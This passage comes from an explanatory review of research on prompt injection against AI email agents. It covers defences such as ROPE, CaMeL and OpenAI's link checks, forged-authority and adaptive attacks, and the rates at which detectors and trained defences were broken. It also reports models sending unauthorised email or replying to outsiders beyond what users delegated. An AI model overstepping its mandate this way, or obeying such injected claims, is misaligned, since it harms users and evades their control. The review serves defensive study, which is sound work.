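Here π(*f*, *p*) is the rule for that input, and Admₜ is the set of values the rule accepts at step *t*. Most rules accept only values that appear in the user's request, her own records or content from a source she named.

In one test, the user said that Lily had emailed her a link to a shared document, and asked the agent to download the document, summarise it and email the summary to Lily. The request contained neither the link nor Lily's address, but ROPE accepted both because they appeared in content from the sources the user had named. An impostor who signed an email "Lily" could not have supplied them. Two earlier defences failed the same test. DRIFT derives its expectations from the request alone. The agent it protected guessed an address for Lily,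 and DRIFT then rejected her real one. PFI hides untrusted content, and the agent it protected sent the summary to the user herself.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write will never reach a tool input whose rule depends on where the value came from. The proof assumes that sender identities are genuine and that the developers' list of tools and inputs is complete. An attacker cannot change the decision about a given value by rewording an injection, but may still be able to steer the agent towards the wrong recipient when several are acceptable. Some inputs are also unrestricted, including the wording of an email the user has asked the agent to write.

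The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, the benchmark in which agents must adapt their plans to what they read. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. With DRIFT, the agent completed 18.3%. The researchers also used a program that repeatedly revised its attacks against the running defence. These attacks hardly affected ROPE, but with Qwen3-235B as the agent, they raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5%.

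CaMeL did not complete a single AgentDyn task with any of the four models tested. This is partly expected, because a program written in advance cannot easily adapt to what the agent finds. But 22 of the 60 tasks specified the action and every detail, so the result may also reflect how the researchers adapted CaMeL to the benchmark's tools. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because Ma and colleagues were testing their own system against its competitors. They also used a router, Claude Opus 4.8, that was far newer than the GPT-4o-mini agent it protected.

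Even so, ROPE shows that firm limits can have much smaller drawbacks than they did in the 2025 systems, at least when the user's request names the people or sources the agent should rely on, which "Tidy my inbox" does not.

### Controlling what leaves

OpenAI combines model training with limits outside the model. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. For a filter, recognising such an attack is much like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore wants to limit the harm even when the manipulation succeeds.

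OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service employee who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will claim that a refund never arrived, and some may threaten the employee. The employer provides rules and training but expects that someone will eventually mislead the employee anyway, so its software caps the refunds each customer can receive and flags suspicious emails. It advises developers to build the controls they would place on a human in the agent's position.

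OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from conventional security, to decide where to put controls. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attack needs both, so an agent can keep both if there is a check between them. This makes the approach more permissive than the Rule of Two.

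One such check, Safe Url, looks for attempts by ChatGPT to send a third party information it obtained during the conversation. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail before this point because the agent has been trained to refuse them. If an attack does get the agent to comply, the system either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to continue.

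Even opening a link can leak information, because the website receives the full address and an attacker may have induced the agent to include private data in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the safeguard:

1. A separate program crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When the agent is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the record.
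3. If the address is there, the agent can open it. Since the address was public independently of any user's conversation, it is unlikely to contain this user's data.
4. If it is not there, the system tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites instead, but thought that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Its chosen method could cause the same problem in an inbox, because newsletter unsubscribe links are often unique to the subscriber and so would not appear in a public record. An agent unsubscribing from fifty newsletters could trigger fifty warnings. OpenAI also says that the check protects only against leaks through the address and does not make the page's content trustworthy.

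OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) covers what an agent is authorized to do as well as how data moves. In one example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to expire. Renewing it would keep the invoices moving, and both the vendor and the amount may be within the payment system's limits. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials limited to the task, with separate approval for any new commitment. It also suggests judging a deployment by the most serious action the agent could complete before someone else has to make a decision.

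A program outside the model can enforce a mandate only if it can check whether the agent is following it. A company can write such a mandate for routine invoices, but few people have written one for their own inbox.

### A risk that may never go away

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also recommends limits that do not depend on the model. David C of the NCSC doubts that developers can ever rule out prompt injection. Engineers can fix ordinary confused deputy flaws, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

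He still sees some value in training and in marking third-party content so that the model can recognise it. But he wants designers to focus on safeguards that restrict what the system can do and contain no language model. He warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He also recommends detailed logs. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning.

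David C fears that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection as they add language models to most of their applications. Developers had built databases into a large share of the web before most of them took the attack seriously, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

Willison's simplest design rule comes from an online discussion with Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can send the user an email but cannot read her bank statements or write to her employer in her name, so an agent that has just opened the stranger's email should not be able to either. Nearly everything in an inbox comes from someone else, so an ordinary agent that followed this rule would have almost no privileges for most of the job, unless its designers separated reading from acting, as CaMeL does.

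## Judging each request by its context

A rule based on where text came from works badly when a stranger's email contains a fact the agent needs. Suppose a user manages her team's travel budget and lets her agent pass refund claims to the finance office once the department head has approved them. A stranger emails to request a refund for a train fare and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pass the claim on only if the approval is real, but the email could be worded the same way if the stranger made it up.

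Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use a refund email like this one to challenge how most researchers think about the problem. They argue that the agent has to work out whether a request is legitimate, and that it cannot do this by separating instructions from data. The refund email is a problem because it contains a statement that may be false. An agent trained to obey nothing in the email could still believe the statement, but ignoring it would mean rejecting genuine claims.

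*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a growing consensus that separating instructions from data is a central security problem for products built on language models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian challenge this view. They accept that separation suits simple jobs, but say that on longer ones an agent meets instructions everywhere, including in colleagues' messages and its own saved notes, and cannot do its work without using some of them.

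They also say that a design such as CaMeL, which isolates the agent's plan from what it reads, would block the refund even when the approval is real. That seems too strong, because the plan could include a step that looks up the approval in the company's expenses system. But the objection holds when the email is the only evidence the agent can get.

### The five parts of a request

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context, whether or not the information is secret. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which may be appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support. An agent that is allowed to read the address therefore still has to decide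 where it is appropriate to send it.

Nissenbaum describes every flow by five parameters. Earlier research on language models mostly used them to judge what an agent may disclose, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend them to whether it should act at all. For the refund email, they could look like this:

| Parameter | What the agent has to establish | The refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | A colleague, if the address is genuine |
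| Receiver | Who gets the result of the action? | The finance office |
| Subject | Whose data or interests does it affect? | The colleague, and the department that pays |
| Information type | What data or action does the request involve? | A payment instruction with bank details |
| Transmission principle | On what authority may the agent act? | The user's permission to pass on claims the department head has approved |

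The agent can fill in most of this table from the email and the user's address book. The last row depends on what the department head did, and the agent's only source for that is the person asking for money.

After filling in the parameters, the agent has to judge whether the action would be legitimate, which includes asking whom it would help or harm. In another of the paper's examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting and may take his business elsewhere. Confirming serves the user's interests if this is true, but if it is false, an attacker is using those interests to get the agent to act.

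Someone also has to supply the norms. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), early computer scientists took them from legislation and wrote them in formal logic, while later ones surveyed people about what they found appropriate. A survey could show that most people would let an agent confirm a dental appointment, but it couldn't show what this user wants done with her team's refunds. Only her mandate, which is mostly unwritten, would settle that.

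Models do not reliably apply such norms either. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier study, PrivacyLens, in which models often behaved differently when they acted as agents than when they answered direct questions, and leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions.

### Two emails the agent cannot tell apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of judgment will help in some cases, and they prove a small theorem about them. Let *w*⁺ be a situation in which the department head approved the refund, and *w*⁻ one in which a fraudster invented the approval. *O* is everything the agent has when it decides, including its history with the user and the results of any checks. The agent cannot distinguish the two situations if

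*O*(*w*⁺) = *O*(*w*⁻)

Whatever rule the agent follows, it can respond only to what it observes. If it passes on the genuine claim with probability *p*, it must pass on the forged one with probability *p* too. Two kinds of error follow, and their rates always add up to one:

(share of forgeries carried out) + (share of genuine claims blocked) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of these rates is therefore 50% or more. If the agent always makes the same decision, one of them is 100%.

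To see what this means in practice, imagine 1,000 refund emails that look alike to the agent, 990 of them genuine and 10 forged. On average, the agent's errors would be:

| *p* | Forged claims carried out | Genuine claims blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 891 |
| 0 | 0 | 990 |

The theorem doesn't determine which row is best, because that depends on what each error costs. If a forged refund loses the department $500 and blocking a genuine one wastes $5 of somebody's time, passing everything on costs $5,000 and blocking everything costs $4,950. Intermediate values of *p* give costs between these two, so the agent gains nothing by deciding at random. But these figures hold only if fraudsters keep sending ten emails per thousand. If they notice that the agent pays and send twenty in the next thousand, passing everything on costs $10,000.

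### Breaking the tie

The tie lasts only while the agent has the same information in both situations. If it can find a record of every real approval in the expenses system, it can pass on all 990 genuine claims and none of the forgeries. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the theorem then no longer applies to this pair.

Real records are usually incomplete. If the department head enters 80% of his approvals in the system and gives the rest in conversation, the check clears 792 claims. The other 198 genuine claims look the same to the agent as the 10 forgeries. The agent can ask the user about those 208, which is tiresome but much better than asking about all 1,000.

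A check also has to cover the claim the request depends on. Verifying the sender's identity would expose a stranger posing as a colleague, but not a real colleague who lies about the approval. The user may not know whether the approval was given and might have to phone the department head. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) notes that human approval based on inspecting a source also depends on whether the review screen shows the content the agent received.

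### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes a pair of situations that the agent cannot distinguish. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in their appendix that it does not show such a pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm determines what is appropriate. The theorem takes that norm as given. In their abstract, they suggest that an adversary can always construct a context in which a blocked flow appears legitimate, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

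They expect indistinguishable cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible because an agent that never consults anyone has fewer ways to settle a doubt. A better model would not solve the problem, because the evidence needed to tell the cases apart is missing. A human assistant who had to decide from the email alone would have the same difficulty.

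*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) presents a different impossibility result, for programs that rewrite text before it reaches a model. If such a program rewrites similar inputs in similar ways and leaves every safe input unchanged, it cannot make every output safe. This result does not cover systems that may reject an input, whereas Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem covers agents that refuse, because refusing a genuine request counts as an error under it.

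### When the user asked only for a summary

To test how well agents judge requests, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, where the writer either claimed that somebody had already authorised the user's assistant to reply or made a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine.

The agent could send email and had general instructions to act when appropriate, for instance when the user had authorised it. Each email came with either a restrictive or a permissive user request. The restrictive request only required the agent to read the email, for example to summarise it, so the agent was never supposed to send anything. The permissive request asked for a reply, so the agent was nearly always supposed to send one.

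The researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra preference training against injections. The table gives the share of cases in which each sent an email:

| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claim of authority | Reply requested, neutral email | Reply requested, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
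| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The model trained for safety sent far more unauthorised email than the one it was built from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. The training may have taught the model to resist only certain patterns of wording, or it may have relied on the simplifying assumption that outside content never justifies an action.

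The false claims made little difference, raising the rate of unauthorised sending by about four percentage points in the base model and three in SecAlign. Both models sent these emails mostly because someone wanted a reply, although the user had asked only for a summary. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of overstepping, and an attacker could have prompted most of these emails without lying.

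The training result covers one method and one model family, which Meta released in late 2024. Newer training may do better. *SecPO* (2026), for example, reports that the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time on the paper's own model and 94.0% of the time on Meta's SecAlign. But a model could get better at resisting injections without getting better at respecting a request for a summary.

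SecAlign's training also made it less likely to warn the user that someone was trying to misuse her agent. In a separate test, the two models summarised emails containing about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public competition, with instructions to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent anything, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

The researchers also ran the paired emails through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two Meta classifiers that detect prompt injections. They measured how often each classifier would rate a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59. These scores are partly due to the study's design, because the researchers had excluded the wording such classifiers learn to recognise. The classifiers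 also received only the email, which doesn't show whether the user authorised a reply.

### False claims of authority

The emails in that test were fixed, but in the next one Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacker revise them. They picked 150 scenarios in which the user had not authorised the agent to send anything, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the mail agent. A second copy of the model wrote emails containing false claims of authority, and a third judged the agent's response and advised on the next attempt. The attacker had three separate runs per scenario, with up to 15 attempts in each.

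It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. The original, unrevised emails succeeded in 0.67%, or about one in 150. The researchers then tried the best emails on other companies' models without changing them:

| Agent | Success rate of the reused emails |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% |

An ordinary fraudster could not get feedback on 45 attempts, but he might not need it. The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, although the attacker had also read the agent's instructions. Those instructions told the agent to send emails without asking the user whenever it judged sending appropriate, so the user had no chance to settle unclear cases. The test also counted any sent email as a success, typically a routine confirmation, so the 96.7% success rate does not measure the chance of getting an agent to forward a bank statement.

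In a variant, the attacker could appeal only to the user's interests and not claim any authority. These emails rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but reached a 79.0% success rate against GPT-5.2. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as a rough indication, because the attacker kept falsely claiming permission despite this rule.

Language models wrote all these scenarios, which is a reason for caution, but people have also devised attacks that make false claims of authority. OpenAI describes an email, reported to it by outside researchers in 2025, that falsely claimed the user's assistant had full authorisation to process employee records. In testing, the attack worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked it to thoroughly research that day's emails about a new employee process.

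### What earlier requests teach an agent

An agent can learn more about what it is allowed to do from earlier exchanges. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 300 conversations in which a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a named colleague, who later asked for something else. Half the comparison presented the colleague's request on its own, and the other half presented it after one to ten ordinary requests that the agent had carried out correctly.

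| Model | Acted on the out-of-scope request, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests with or without the history, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. The examples seem to have shown them what the user meant by a loosely worded permission.

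Some of the labels are debatable. In one conversation, the user lets the agent "make or update tasks" when a colleague called Lena asks. Lena later asks it to mark a task as high priority, which the researchers count as out of scope, though many managers would call it an update. In 129 of the 300 conversations, however, the final request was much more serious, such as deleting something or sending data out.

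Relying on past requests can also work against the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that someone who shapes the early requests could influence what the agent later treats as normal. And when a user has just connected her inbox, the agent has no record of what she usually allows.

### Two requests in one email

An agent can also treat permission for one action as permission for another. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague forwarded an email from outside the organisation and asked the agent both to do an internal task the user had delegated and to send the outsider a reply the user had not approved. For example, a company's chief lawyer lets her agent log updates on legal cases. A paralegal asks it to update one case and also to tell another firm that the company accepts a contract clause.

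All the models did the permitted task in nearly every scenario. They differed in how often they also wrote to the outsider:

| Model | No stated boundary | User says outside messages need her approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

Nobody was attacking the agent or inventing an approval. One sentence from the user stopped the problem in two models and greatly reduced it in the third. A program outside the model could enforce the same rule by holding every message to an outside address, and with GPT-5.2 that would have been safer. But the user would have to think of the rule first, and if she made it too broad, the agent would keep interrupting her about harmless replies.

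### Influence and permission

There appears to be no published reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, but other researchers have encountered the same difficulty. Some guardrails, programs that check an agent's actions, measure how strongly outside text influenced a proposed action. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, show why this measure can mislead. A user asks her agent to transfer money to Alice but does not give the account number, so the agent looks it up. The number has to influence the transfer, and this influence is harmless. If an injection changes the recipient to Mallory, outside text has again influenced the transfer, but without the user's permission.

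The researchers built 24 cases in which they moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and changed nothing else. In all 24, the action became more suspicious by the guardrail's measure. On average, moving the detail changed the measure more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did.

They also tested AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues that checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less control over it. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But in a live test with conflicting outside text, it cut the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. A measure of influence can therefore catch attacks even though it is a poor guide to what the user allowed. Both tests were small, and the live one used only 14 tasks.

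*ARGUS* (2026) makes a similar point about defences that infer the agent's permissions from the user's request. Allowing a tool does not settle whether a decision the agent bases on what it has read is legitimate. In the paper's tests, one of these defences, ToolFilter, reduced attack success from 28.8% to 8.8%, but utility without an attack fell from 92.5% to 65.0%.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) takes the opposite position, that developers must enforce the authority of instructions outside the model, with cryptographic proof of origin where feasible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also calls for better separation, but argues that it would prevent many attacks and still probably not be enough. An agent that has followed no outside instruction can still put false data in a tool call, such as a wrong account number in a payment.

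Proof of origin would help with the refund only if the department head signed the approval itself. *ContextLure* (2026) therefore separates provenance from permission. It recommends checking every consequential tool call against a record of permissions that the agent does not maintain, and requiring authenticated confirmation for the most serious calls.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not reject such controls. They propose training models on scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user delegated, and adding a separate system that checks claims against reliable records. For the refund email, the model would identify that the decision depends on the department head's approval, and ordinary software would check the expenses system for that approval.

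## Does trained resistance hold against attackers who adapt?

Recent models resist most of the injections in published tests. People who rely on training as a defence take this as a sign that agents are becoming safer. Sceptics reply that the models have only learned to resist known attacks, and that attackers can switch to others. Several research groups have now tested this by writing new attacks for particular models or defences.

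### What a fixed test leaves out

A fixed test set is a list of injections written before the test began. A model can do well on it because its developer trained it on the same attacks or similar ones, or because the attacks exploit weaknesses of older models. The test also gives every attack equal weight, whereas a real attacker uses whichever one works best.

Let *S*(*a*) be the share of attempts in which attack *a* succeeds, *T* the attacks in the test and *A* all the attacks anyone could write. Then

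average of *S* over *T* ≤ highest *S* in *T* ≤ highest *S* in *A*

Most tests measure how often a fixed set of attacks succeeds. The danger from a determined attacker depends on how often the best attack they can find succeeds, and a fixed test puts no upper limit on that rate. Tests with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, come closer to measuring it. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let an attacker revise its emails, for example, the success rate against one model rose from under 1% to 96.7%.

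### One success in a hundred attempts

An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate, 100 attempts succeed at least once about 63% of the time:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
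| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose that one wording in a hundred always works on a certain agent and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times still has a 1% chance of success.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the formula implies. But the provider may block the attack after the first few reports. The formula shows that a small success rate can add up over repeated attempts, but it can't predict how many attempts a particular attacker will need.

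### The CAISI experiments, January 2025

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effects of new attacks and repeated attempts in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024, which was then one of the best models at resisting the attacks in AgentDojo.

CAISI worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. They developed new attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace setting and tested them on the rest. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, although the red teamers had not designed them for those.

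The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the attacks. The 11% figure alone would have made this agent look far safer than it was.

To study repeated attacks, CAISI chose five outcomes an attacker might want, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each outcome, the average rose to 80%.

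If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded. The actual figure was lower because some of the five outcomes were harder to bring about than others. For example, the agent often ran a malicious program but seldom stole files. A user can learn little about her own risk from an average over such different outcomes, since a harmless email and a stolen archive count the same.

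Anthropic has replaced this model several times since, so the percentages do not describe a current agent.

### Twelve published defences, October 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the criticism came from inside companies that train their models to resist injections.

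The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. Some methods were automatic, such as having a language model propose attacks, score the results and improve the best ones. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The results for the ten defences that deal with prompt injection were as follows:

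| Kind of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra training of the model | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Extra training of the model | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that detects injections | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate model that detects injections | PIGuard | 71% |
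| A check the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| A check the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so the table's rows are not comparable, and PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the ten. Comparing old and new attacks on the same defence is more informative. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, compared with 96% under the new attacks in the table.

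These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. They could use a lot of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, they saw its confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all but did not measure the effort required. However, the people in the competition had only limited feedback and still broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

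None of the 12 defences works like CaMeL or FIDES, which use ordinary software to enforce fixed rules about data and actions. The study is therefore evidence against relying on trained models, including those used as detectors, but it does not test this kind of enforcement. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* also draws on earlier research on image recognition, where training a system on a fixed collection of manipulated images did not protect it from new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the system, and only against those kinds of attack. OpenAI's retraining loop for its browser agent follows this approach, but the paper does not test that loop.

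### A working mailbox, May 2026

AgentDojo uses invented mailboxes, while *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the agent OpenClaw on real accounts that the researchers controlled. OpenClaw ran on a virtual machine with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The researchers prepared 169 attacks, each with one of five aims, such as sending out a summary of the inbox or emptying the wallet. A language model judged the results, and the researchers checked its verdicts against sent mail, transaction records and other traces.

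Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded in 18 to 50 of the 169 cases (10.7% to 29.6%), depending on which of five models from different companies it used.

All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model. Of the other 154 attacks, 50 of which arrived by email, about three succeeded against the most resistant model and about 35 against the least resistant. The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the test contains, and the most resistant model's rate of 10.7% is not the risk to a user who has connected only her email.

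The failures in group chats may come from the software around the model rather than the model itself. Zhao and colleagues point out that this software can pass on a stranger's group message under a role that the model takes instructions from. Training a model to respect roles does not help if the software assigns the wrong one.

The researchers then added a filter on incoming text and a check on every tool call before it ran. In tests with GPT-5.3-Codex, these defenses stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded, either by blocking the action or by asking a person to review it. In ordinary work, they interrupted about nine of 899 tool calls (1%).

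That is a small drawback, but Zhao and colleagues designed the protection around their own test and warn against treating it as a general solution. *The Attacker Moves Second* also gives reason to distrust a perfect score against 169 prepared attacks. LivePI makes the agent's surroundings more realistic, but its attackers do not adapt.

### Small changes to the right answer, October 2026

A test can also miss a weakness if none of its attackers pursue a goal that would expose it. Many injections in fixed tests direct the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password while it sets up a payment. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, studied what they call near-target injections, which change one part of the task and leave most of it intact. For example, the agent announces a workshop for 11 a.m. instead of 10, or schedules a payment of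 51 instead of 50.

A model might learn to reject text that plainly leads away from the task but still accept a change that seems to be part of it. To test this, the researchers had a language model write injections based on the correct result of each task. Some were meant to produce a wrong result and others a harmful one, such as disclosing a private phone number. For comparison, they used ordinary injections with goals unrelated to the task.

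Seven models each faced three attempts per task. Every model received the same injections, and nobody revised them along the way. The models had no additional defence while they ran, so these figures describe the models alone. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the seven:

| Test | Aim of the injection | One attempt succeeds | At least one of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents, summaries and code | Unrelated to the task | 0.1–6.0% | 0.3–15.5% |
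| | Wrong result | 3.7–27.1% | 9.6–51.3% |
| | Harmful result | 1.5–16.7% | 4.1–32.8% |
| Agent tasks from AgentDojo | Unrelated to the task | 0.0–2.2% | 1.5–5.9% |
| | Wrong result | 3.4–16.4% | 7.5–32.4% |
| | Harmful result | 1.4–5.7% | 2.8–12.8% |

On every model in the document and code tests, one attempt at a wrong result succeeded more often than three ordinary attempts. On Meta SecAlign, at least one of three ordinary attempts succeeded in 3.2% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for three attempts at a wrong result.

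Here too, repeating the attack helped less than the formula predicts. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a wrong result in 15.9% of single attempts. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would have succeeded on 40% of tasks. The actual figure was 33%, presumably because some tasks were easier to corrupt than others.

The agent results are less certain than the others. Gong and colleagues counted a near-target attack as successful once the agent made the matching tool call, but judged ordinary attacks by the resulting state of the accounts, so part of the gap between the two may come from the scoring. They also gave the correct result to the program that wrote the injections. A stranger would not always know that result, though someone who sends an invoice knows the correct amount.

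Near-target injections don't help every attacker. A thief who wants bank statements gains nothing from changing a workshop's start time, and Gong and colleagues leave open whether the approach would make the statements easier to steal. Their finding matters most for attackers who can profit from a small change, such as a different payment amount, which a user is also less likely to notice.

### When more training attacks did not help, November 2026

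If fixed attacks make poor training material, a developer could generate thousands of new ones. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a better defence. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on more tasks and found more successful attacks against both models. On Qwen3-4B, it found 7,132, compared with 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

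The researchers then retrained each model on each collection, once by reinforcement learning and once by having it imitate correct behaviour. They tested the results on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks the models had not seen, two of which could revise themselves over about 250 attempts. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked:

| Model | Training method | Trained on the smaller collection | Trained on the larger collection |
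|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is big enough to mean much. The others are differences of one or two tasks and could easily be chance. On Llama-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size, with 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than a random selection would give. These results suggest only that collecting more attacks does not reliably make a model more resistant.

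He, Wang and colleagues suspect that the attack programs kept rewording a few techniques. Both programs receive some encouragement to vary the wording of their attacks, but not the technique. To measure the variety of techniques, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack had redirected the agent, and condensed these descriptions into a short catalogue. They then scored how well the catalogue explained attacks from other sources, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two existing programs, the score stopped rising early in training.

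Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for finding something new:

extra reward = (1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 − how well the catalogue explains it)

A reworded copy of a known technique earns almost nothing. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether each step serves the user's request. The researchers tested the complete system on three models against the two attacks that revise themselves:

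| Model | Tasks hijacked before training | After training with PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 3 and 7 of 40 | 0 and 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 and 28 of 40 | 1 and 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 and 37 of 40 | 2 and 4 |

Training hardly reduced the models' usefulness. Without an attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8% of its tasks after training, compared with 93.8% before. These results are the best evidence in these studies that training can help against an attacker who adapts, and they suggest that training does more than teach a model to recognise old attacks.

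However, the attackers were fairly weak. A small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, without instructions aimed specifically at PIPETTE. The same two programs hijacked at most 5 of 40 tasks on a Llama-8B version of Meta SecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues had reached a 96% success rate against Meta SecAlign. The models and tasks differed, but the gap suggests that some adaptive attacks can be far stronger than others. The sample is also small, so even with no successes in 40 randomly chosen tasks, the true success rate could be as high as 7%. An independent team with a stronger attacker would provide a much better test.

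### What developers publish

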